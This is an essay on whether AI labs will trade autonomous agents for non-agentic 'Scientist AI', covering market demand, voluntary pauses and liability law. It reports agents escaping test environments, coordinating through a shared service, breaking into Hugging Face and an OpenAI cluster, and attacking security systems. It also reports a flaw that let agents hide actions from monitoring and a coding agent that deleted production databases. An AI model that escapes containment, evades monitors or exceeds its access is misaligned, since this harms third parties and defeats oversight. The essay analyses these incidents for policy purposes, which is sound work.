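Google's public position is now nearly the opposite of the case for Scientist AI. Kohli and Matias write that a new era of discovery "won't come from narrow, specialized models, but general agents". Google's Science Skills package lets agents use the AlphaFold database and AlphaGenome as tools. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that the company is testing AlphaFold as a tool for Co-Scientist with selected researchers.

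Anthropic sells the same combination. Its *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that plans an analysis, starts other agents, writes and runs code on the laboratory's computers, and calls other organisations' predictors, such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3. The agent asks before using new resources. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist who studies brain tumours, told Anthropic that Claude Science helped his group finish genetic analyses in about a tenth of the time, and the group checked the results independently.

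OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is harder to classify, because customers can use it as an assistant in ChatGPT or as an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports a test that suits a predictor well, in which the model predicted the function of unpublished RNA sequences. The best of its ten attempts beat 95 per cent of 57 earlier scores by human experts. Counting only the best attempt favours the model unless the experts also had several tries. Despite this result in prediction, OpenAI says it will develop the series for long projects that use many tools.

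Smaller companies have also moved toward agents. Boltz charges for its predictors by use, but its own chemists and protein engineers now run them mainly through agents such as Claude Code, according to R&D World's *NVIDIA Announces BioNeMo Agent Toolkit with traction from nearly 50 partners*. Sapio Sciences, which makes electronic laboratory notebooks, began with a chat box for asking questions about stored data. Sapio executive Rob Brown told R&D World that after the company connected it to Anthropic's Claude Cowork, they realised they had built an agent.

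| System | Class | What it does by itself | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, AlphaGenome | Predictor | Estimates a structure or the effect of a DNA change | Choose the question and act on the answer |
| Co-Scientist | Agent that only proposes | Searches the literature, then generates and ranks hypotheses | Choose which to test and run the experiments |
| GPT-Rosalind | Assistant or agent, depending on use | Answers questions or works through an analysis with tools | Set the task and judge the result |
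| AlphaEvolve | Agent working in software | Writes, runs and selects programs | Define the problem and how to score it |
| Claude Science, Kosmos | Agent working in software | Runs analyses over many steps | Supply the goal and data, and check the findings |
| GPT-5.4 with Maria | Agent with a laboratory | Proposes, plans and runs reactions | Choose among proposals, correct plans and repeat key results |

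The newer products are more autonomous, but companies still release predictors, including AlphaGenome and the two that Boltz launched in June 2026, so agents have incorporated predictors without replacing them. The growth in autonomy is also mostly in software. In the laboratory results from Google and from OpenAI's work with Molecule.one, people decided which of the AI's ideas to test.

Some startups want to reduce that human role further. Medra, which opened an automated laboratory in San Francisco in April 2026, promises experiments "with minimal human intervention" while scientists set the goals. Lila Sciences is building laboratories where AI can test its own hypotheses. It raised $235 million in September 2025 at a valuation of about $1.23 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025). That valuation is roughly a thousandth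 of Anthropic's at its offer price.

Science also looks like a small source of revenue for the labs so far. OpenAI began charging published prices for GPT-Rosalind only in October 2026. Google's business versions of Co-Scientist were still in private preview in May, with customers including the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo. Anthropic has offered up to $30,000 in credits to each of 50 research projects, a maximum of $1.5 million. The announcements name well-known customers but don't include sales figures. A lab could therefore sell scientists a non-agentic product without risking much, but the profit would offset little of the cost of giving up agents elsewhere.

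### What drug companies ask for

The Pistoia Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes collaboration in life-science research, polled people at its April 2026 London conference, which 300 industry leaders attended. According to its *London 2026 Conference Press Release* (2026), 54 per cent said teams that write regulatory submissions and reports were benefiting most from AI. Another 21 per cent named research analysis, 13 per cent named automating scientific workflows and experiments, and 1 per cent named the wet lab, where scientists handle chemicals and living material.

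The 1 per cent may understate how many people saw value in the wet lab. R&D World reports that another 9 per cent saw an impact in decision support, which brings the total to 98 per cent. Each person therefore seems to have chosen one area, so the other 99 per cent may have seen some value in the wet lab but more elsewhere. The Alliance doesn't say how many of the 300 answered.

The poll is still discouraging for sellers of autonomous laboratories, and not much better for sellers of a predictor. Companies were benefiting most from help with writing. Decision support, the job closest to what Scientist AI would do, ranked nearly as low as autonomous laboratories.

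Christian Baber, the Alliance's chief portfolio officer, told R&D World that drug companies are settling on a firm rule that a person must review any language model output before it reaches an important outside system. He said companies use models for drafts, not final versions, and send nothing straight from a model to a regulator.

This rule limits what an agent may do alone, but an agent can still save more time than a non-agentic system. Suppose a regulatory report takes 40 hours to write and eight to check. An agent that drafts it in an hour cuts the total from 48 hours to nine, even if a person checks every line. A system that only returned probabilities would leave most of the writing to people. The rule removes the agent's advantage only when the human decision takes most of the time.

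Some vendors also restrict agents without giving them up. Sapio's agent turns a scientist's question into a database query, so the numbers come from the database and the language model cannot invent them. Its software logs what the person and the AI each did, and the scientist signs the experiment. Potato, a company that automates laboratory work, lets a language model propose ideas but leaves volumes and robot movements to conventional software that gives the same result every time. Ryan Kosai, its chief technology officer, said that being 95 per cent right about volumes can invalidate a whole experiment. Potato's approach is the closest of these to Scientist AI, since the model proposes ideas and software that people can inspect carries out the work, but it does not require the model to be free of goals.

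Some buyers want more autonomy. Aviv Regev, who leads research at the drug company Genentech, says in a testimonial for Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* that her company is building towards "autonomous, closed-loop discovery". Anthropic chose the quotation, so it shows that such customers exist but doesn't show how many there are.

Scientists' distrust of language models is the best opening for a non-agentic design. In a Nature poll of 1,907 scientists in June 2026, 63 per cent thought the risks of using language models for data analysis and the scientific literature outweighed the benefits. In Anthropic's interviews, 91 per cent of scientists wanted more AI in their research, but Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) reports that 79 per cent named trust and reliability as the main barrier. A predictor with well-calibrated probabilities would address that complaint,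 but it would have to compete with agents that show their code, cite their sources and wait for human approval. Brown calls such supervised systems a "stepping stone" to autonomous research, because scientists feel in control while they use them. If he is right, human review will make buyers comfortable with agents and give them less reason to want a system without goals.

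## What happened when companies restrained their agents voluntarily

Customers who are comfortable with supervised agents will not push labs to give up agents, so without a law, labs would have to restrain themselves. Labs have promised restraint since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work on agents. Stopping delayed their work and cost them money, so it is better evidence of how far labs will restrain themselves than anything their leaders say.

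### Promises made in advance

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine others joined them over the next year. The commitments included testing models before release, publishing what their systems can and cannot do, and protecting their models' weights from theft. None limited how autonomous a system could be, and one was to build and deploy frontier AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

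In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, giving credit for what each company had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

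A company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing publicly about it would also have scored zero, so the figures may understate what the companies did. Still, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten policy, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

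The change fits the race models described earlier, in which a lab that stops alone loses ground. A promise to pause only with a large lead can apply to at most one company at a time, the one that would lose the least by stopping. Anthropic still paused some of its training within six months of dropping the pledge.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training that were supposed to be working separately in sealed environments discovered in May that they could leave notes for one another in a shared software service. They later found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed within days.

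The tests asked agents to exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere and shared what they found. By 12 July, they had broken into Hugging Face's servers. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

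Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later, and the company connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had also hacked four other services.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. It therefore had reasons to stop much earlier, but it stopped only after its agents had harmed another company.

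### The August pauses

OpenAI first halted any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which runs could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. Work on customer products continued throughout.

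OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. By comparison, Anthropic took in $15 million about every two hours in the third quarter.

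The lasting burden is larger. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and it now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its stronger models. OpenAI chose to accept this overhead, and companies rarely publish such figures for something like a guardrail.

OpenAI slowed development of Astra, its next flagship, for a different reason. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Its safety framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

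This is the best example of a written company rule slowing an agent before it had hurt anyone, since Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. But the slowdown was short. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release on 1 September, 25 days after the announcement. It limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and warned other customers that the safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

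Anthropic's pause also followed break-ins. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems because someone had misconfigured a test environment. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in all these tests were deliberately run without cyber safeguards.

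Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to a summary by OODA Loop. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review or better monitoring. Anthropic gave no date for restarting the outside tests.

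Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams had stopped developing new features. According to Gizmodo, the reassignment began in early April, before the July incidents and at about the time Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of its hacking abilities. The move is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will give up product work when it finds that a model is dangerous, even if nobody has yet been hurt.

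### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped its staff from using them. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws.

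After repairs, OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, this time without internet access. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not say how much the pause cost.

During that pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented staying within scope as a strength of the original Astra. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of cases to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task, while Astra never did.

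The shelving is the most impressive restraint on record, because OpenAI gave up a finished or nearly finished product while its rivals kept selling theirs. Jasper Jackson argued in the AI publication Transformer that it looked like a good decision, but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. When the choice is voluntary, a company is also free to release the model.

OpenAI kept selling the original Astra. On 2 December, it also agreed to supply Astra and Sol 6.2, another GPT-6 model, to users of the coding tool Grok Build, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI's training pauses had ended two months earlier.

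### Attempts to act together

Soon after the Hugging Face attack, leading safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. When OpenAI announced its August pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly said it was important to start building tools for pacing "across labs and across countries". On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally.

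| Step | What it commits anyone to do | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' letter, after the July attack | Nothing | Nobody |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it | Each company itself |
| White House accord, September | The companies that signed promised to use independent auditors or evaluators | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
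| Anthropic's arrangement with METR, October | Anthropic gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's | METR can publish its findings but cannot stop work |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, November | OpenAI gives access for particular projects | The assessors can publish within agreed limits |
| Planned standards body | Nothing yet | Unknown, but without government oversight |

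Amodei called the evaluators the key step in verifying any promise about pace. They would check whether a lab followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Recent failures support the idea. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as its models later showed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do such work itself, so it has an interest in the argument.

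In a trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into the company. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to say if it had.

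Anthropic has since offered better terms. It cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can ask METR to redact information in a few categories agreed beforehand, including customers' data, legal matters and model design, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to a lab should do this job.

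Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. The last objection is the most serious, because the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent answer to a government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

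Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's version is weaker than what Altman promised. The agreements of 16 November cover Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the assessors' main purpose in Amodei's proposal.

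Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. He also reports that three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed think the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. The researchers have a grievance, but the published terms support their view.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their standards body by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Competition law could limit what it does. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) explains that some legal experts think an agreed pause could illegally restrict output. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate or at least permit the cooperation, through a standards body or legal waivers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, didn't expect to need a waiver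 and compared the talks to airlines sharing safety information.

The airline comparison works for incident reports and test methods. It would not cover an agreement to give up agents, because airlines that share safety data still compete to sell flights. Labs that agreed to stop selling their most profitable product would clearly be restricting output. Voluntary adoption of Scientist AI as a replacement for agents therefore has a legal problem that voluntary safety standards may not have, unless each lab switches independently or a government approves the agreement.

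The proposal also faces political resistance. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name". Gomez competes with the three companies, but smaller firms have reason to worry if the market leaders write the standards.

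### Where the effort went

No company appears to have announced moving staff, money or computing power to a non-agentic design in response to these events. Some may be experimenting privately, but they could have mentioned it when they explained how they would make AI safer.

The companies put their effort into securing and monitoring agents. At OpenAI, the time researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent from January to September, partly because existing researchers moved to that work, and growth picked up after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These substantial sums show that labs spend more than they have to.

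Agent use grew at the same time. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62 per cent more than in September. After learning that their agents could break out of test environments, the labs built better environments and ran more agents in them.

Some of the changes resemble parts of Bengio's design. When OpenAI barred its research models from the internet, it reduced their affordances, the actions open to them. But Scientist AI has only one action by design, whereas OpenAI's models still have many and are only blocked from using some. OpenAI's approach therefore depends heavily on the quality of the barrier, as it found when agents escaped during its own security tests.

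OpenAI's production monitoring comes closer to a guardrail. Classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions, stop those that may be unauthorised, and in some products ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. Bengio and colleagues proposed a similar procedure, but OpenAI built its version from its own models, without the separate predictor that is supposed to make the judgement trustworthy. This supports the prediction that labs will adopt guardrails, but leaves open whether they will ever use Scientist AI as one.

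### The case for optimism

Optimists can point out that OpenAI delayed one model and shelved another, and that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and suspended new features, all without any known order from a regulator. OpenAI also revealed a commercial secret in November when it published its models' perplexity scores. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, wrote that the scores would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

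The timing is also encouraging. OpenAI announced its August pause on the 18th and Anthropic disclosed its own on the 31st, after much of the pausing was over. Each company may therefore have stopped without knowing that its rival would, although Lehane said in mid-September that the labs had been discussing safety for several weeks. If a lab will stop without being sure that others will, the prisoner's dilemma described earlier is less of an obstacle to voluntary restraint than it seems.

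However, the payoffs in that dilemma were for giving up agents, which would cost a lab much more than the pauses did. A lab's willingness to pause therefore doesn't show that it would give up agents. Suppose a lab earns $60 billion a year and a new model would add 5 per cent to its sales. Delaying the model by a month costs $250 million. If agents bring in half of the lab's revenue, giving them up costs $2.5 billion a month for as long as rivals sell agents. Over a year, that is 120 times the cost of the delay.

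The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. OpenAI's agents had taken over part of its own research infrastructure, and a lab can't trust models that come out of a compromised training environment. OpenAI and Anthropic bore an unusually large share of the danger in these cases, along with the embarrassment. They would have less reason to hold back if the harm fell on strangers and couldn't be traced to them.

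The pauses did not clearly slow the industry either. Mowshowitz sees a sharp improvement in OpenAI's perplexity figures between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and the company's unreleased next model does better still. Nobody knows how far OpenAI would have got without pausing, but these results lend some support to Bengio's complaint that the companies' safety efforts "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race".

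Both companies restarted once they judged their own safeguards good enough. They could do that because the faults were mostly in the environments around the agents, which engineers could repair. A lab would have more reason to consider a non-agentic design if it kept finding faults in the agents themselves that it could not train away. GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example so far, because its failure to stay within its authorised scope was a fault in the model itself. OpenAI responded by withholding that model, and two months later it was expanding access to other models in the same family.

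## Whether liability and insurance make agents more expensive

OpenAI and Anthropic had their own reasons to pause, but a lab has much less reason to stop when the harm falls on third parties, unless it has to pay for that harm. Liability law makes it pay by letting victims claim damages, and insurance turns the occasional large claim into a regular premium.

Suppose one in 200 companies that use agents has a $4 million accident each year. An insurer would need $20,000 a year from each company to cover claims, plus its own costs and profit. If only one in 800 companies using a non-agentic system had such an accident, the insurer would need $5,000 for claims. Companies would therefore pay about $15,000 more a year to insure agents. A company whose agents save it $200,000 a year would keep them, but one that saves $10,000 would not.

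In the earlier payoff example, a lab gains by adding a guardrail once it bears more than 10 per cent of the harm its agent causes. It gives up agents whatever its rival does only if it bears more than 35 per cent of the harm, or more than 50 to 60 per cent if a guardrail is available. The effect of liability therefore depends on how much of the harm the law makes labs bear, and on whether they face less liability for systems that only answer questions.

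### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Member states had until 9 December to pass laws implementing it. In June, only Hungary had done so, though ten others had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

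Victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product however the seller supplies it, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, can presume that the product was defective.

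A maker will find it hard to avoid liability by blaming an agent's independence. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A maker also cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software under the maker's control.

Liability can still move to another company. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a company selling an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people. If a pharmacy chain puts its name on an agent built on Claude and the agent sends a patient the wrong medicine, the patient can sue the chain. The chain may then try to recover the money from Anthropic.

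The directive's biggest gap is that only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for financial losses. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. If a drug company's agent orders $2 million worth of the wrong compounds, the company can rely only on its contract with the lab. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face either, because the victim was a company and OpenAI's agents were still in testing.

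The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill gaps in ordinary liability law. It formally withdrew the draft in the second half of 2025, leaving the claims it would have covered to national law, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). This year's incidents have revived the idea. Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the unresolved problems in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, including harm during testing and how to divide responsibility between the companies that build a system and those that use it. But the centrist parties allied with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagree about reviving the rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

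A lab might pay for only a small part of the harm its agents cause. In a hypothetical case where 40 per cent of the harm from an agent fell on people in forms the directive covers, and half of those victims won compensation, the lab would bear 20 per cent of the cost. In the payoff example, that is enough to justify a guardrail but not to give up agents. If only a quarter of the harm happened in Europe and the lab paid nothing elsewhere, its share would be 5 per cent, which is too little to justify even the guardrail.

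The directive also covers non-agentic systems, because a predictor is software too. But a predictor's maker can more easily argue that someone else caused the harm, such as a doctor who read the predicted probability and prescribed a drug. If an agent orders the drug itself, its maker can blame only the customer who set it up. Autonomy therefore probably raises the maker's liability risk somewhat, though courts have yet to apply the new rules.

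### How American courts judge a design

American law varies by state and generally favours makers more. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that American law requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. To prove negligence, a victim has to show what a careful lab would have done differently, which is hard when even the developers don't know why an agent misbehaved.

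Victims can also argue that a product's design was defective. A case about a table saw comes closest to the choice between agents and something safer. In 2005, Carlos Osorio's hand slipped into the blade of a $179 Ryobi saw while he was cutting wood. He argued that the saw should have had SawStop, a device that stops the blade when it senses contact with flesh. Its inventor, Stephen Gass, testified that it would add less than $150 to the price. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, and the First Circuit upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011).

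Under Massachusetts law, jurors weigh how serious and likely the danger is against the feasibility and cost of a safer design and its drawbacks for the product and its users. Ryobi objected that a saw with SawStop would be bigger, heavier and more expensive. The judges answered that the jury could weigh these drawbacks, and that a victim can still win even if nobody was using the safer design at the time.

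A guardrail fits this test well. Like SawStop, it leaves the product doing the same job at some extra cost, with occasional false alarms. Gass admitted that SawStop could go off without anyone touching the blade, especially in wet wood. It would be much harder to present Scientist AI as a safer design for an agent. Ryobi cited decisions in which judges refused to condemn one kind of product just because another kind was safer. One involved a Volkswagen microbus that protected its occupants less well than an ordinary car, and another involved a bullet-resistant vest that covered less of the body so that the wearer could move. A lab could similarly argue that customers buy an agent to get work done, and that a predictor leaves the work to them.

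Those arguments failed for Ryobi, whose customers would still have had a portable saw with the alternative design. They would be stronger for a lab defending agents as a category, because replacing agents with a non-agentic system would leave customers without an agent. So if a court accepted that an agent is a product at all, American design law would give labs a reason to add guardrails but little reason to replace agents.

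Blaming the user also did Ryobi little good. The jury found Osorio 35 per cent at fault, but he kept the full award because Ryobi had also breached its implied warranty that the saw was fit for ordinary use. A lab would have more room to dispute fault, since its customers decide what an agent can access. In April 2026, a coding agent used credentials with too many permissions to delete the production databases of a software company, PocketOS, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The agent's maker could argue that PocketOS should have restricted the agent's access, and PocketOS could reply that the agent broke its safety rules.

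### Why saw makers turned down SawStop

Gass had first tried to license his invention. In August 2000, he showed a prototype at a trade show and asked the established saw makers for royalties of about 8 per cent of wholesale prices. Most of the account that follows comes from the complaint in SawStop's later antitrust suit, which the Fourth Circuit had to assume was true in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015). Several makers tested the device with good results, and Ryobi set up a team to see whether the company could use it.

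The saw makers worried about liability, among other things. If some of them adopted SawStop's device, victims could sue the rest for leaving it out. A lawyer for one company noted that courts might consider the technology infeasible if it stayed off the market for a while. SawStop alleged that the makers met in October 2001, agreed that either all of them or none would adopt it, and chose none. Ryobi agreed to a licence a few months later, then stopped replying. Black & Decker offered a 1 per cent royalty and wanted SawStop to take on liability for various risks. A lab could similarly ask LawZero to take on liability for accidents that LawZero's guardrail missed, which a nonprofit could hardly afford.

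The makers' alleged reasoning shows a weakness in any rule that judges a product against safer ones. In the payoff example, suppose each lab pays for 10 per cent of the harm until somebody shows that a non-agentic system can do the job, and 40 per cent afterwards. The expected payment, *c*, then rises from 2 to 8. While both labs sell agents and *c* is 2, each earns 8. A lab that switched alone would earn 3 and would also give people harmed by its rival's agents a stronger legal case, so neither lab switches first.

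If an outsider such as LawZero proved the design instead, both labs would face a *c* of 8, and each would do better to give up agents whatever its rival did. LawZero's demonstrations could therefore matter even to labs that do not want to buy its product, because they could change what a court considers feasible.

SawStop was such an outsider, and its experience was discouraging. It began selling its own saws in 2004, yet the First Circuit wrote in 2011 that no major maker had adopted the device. At Gass's price, Osorio's $1.5 million would have paid for SawStop on only 10,000 saws, so a large company could lose a few such cases and still save money by leaving it out. The victims were also the saws' users, who could protect themselves by buying a safer saw, an option that strangers harmed by someone else's agent don't have.

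SawStop's antitrust suit failed in 2018 because it had sued too late, according to Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018). People associated with the company had petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission for a mandatory rule in April 2003, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). In 2017 the Commission proposed a rule that would have limited a cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe approached the blade at one metre per second. It revised the proposal in 2023 and withdrew it on 29 September 2025, 22 years after the petition, according to the Federal Register (2025).

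Peter Feldman, the CPSC's acting chairman, said in an announcement that the agency would no longer pursue rules that impose unnecessary costs or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* cites estimates from the National Consumers League, on the other side, that blades injure 54,850 Americans a year at a cost of over $4 billion, or about $73,000 per injury. At $150 a saw, the device would pay for itself if it prevented one injury for every 490 saws.

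The Power Tool Institute, the makers' trade association, argued in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that SawStop's patents could restrict rivals, because some seem to cover any device that reacts quickly enough to contact with the blade. This objection applies less to LawZero, which publishes its theory. SawStop did well enough selling a separate product that Tooltechnic Systems bought it in 2017, but neither lawsuits nor regulators made the rest of the industry adopt the technology.

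### Proposals to charge for autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has proposed liability rules that would directly favour non-agentic systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he says he thinks the danger comes from combining high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy. Today's AI may be capable but narrow, general but in need of constant supervision, or autonomous but limited in scope. An appendix would class building and running a system with high levels of all three as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, which brings strict liability.

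Aguirre's proposal would apply lighter rules to what he calls "Tool AI". Scientist AI would qualify, since it is meant to be general and intelligent but not autonomous. The agent that Bengio wants to build on the Predictor would probably fall under strict liability, even if its training made it honest. In the payoff example, Aguirre's rule would raise *c* for agents and leave the payoffs of 3 and 8 for non-agentic systems unchanged, as a policy meant to encourage replacement should.

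Labs would argue about what counts as an agent. A company could add a button for human approval, let customers click it without reading what they were approving, and claim that its agent was only a supervised tool. Courts would have to judge how much control people really had, and the answer might change whenever a customer changed the settings.

Strict liability also leaves victims to prove that a particular agent caused the harm. Agents are more exposed to such claims than predictors because they leave records of what they did, while a predictor's bad advice may influence a decision without leaving a trace. But labs and their customers hold most of these records. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The EU's disclosure rules would help victims get these records in the cases they cover.

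A company can't pay more than it has under any rule, which is why *c* stopped at 5 in the earlier example, where a lab could pay only 500 of a harm of 2,000. Weil's proposed solution, which he summarises on the Institute for Law & AI's website, is for courts to add punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for, if that harm is linked to the risk of a larger one that it couldn't pay for.

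In the example, the lab has a 1 per cent chance of owing 1,500 more than it can pay, so it escapes an expected payment of 15. Suppose it also has a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, such as a break-in that does little damage. A penalty of 150 for each near miss would collect the missing 15 on average and raise *c* to 20. If near misses were as rare as the disaster, the penalty would have to be 1,500. The lab could pay only 500 of that, but this would still raise *c* to 10, enough to make it give up agents. Weil's method could therefore change the lab's choice without collecting the full amount.

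The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the penalty would have to go well beyond compensation. The recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta caused no reported damage, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, so compensation would be close to nothing. Courts would instead have to estimate the probability that a similar event would become a catastrophe. A lab's lawyers would dispute any figure, and American law would have to change to allow such awards.

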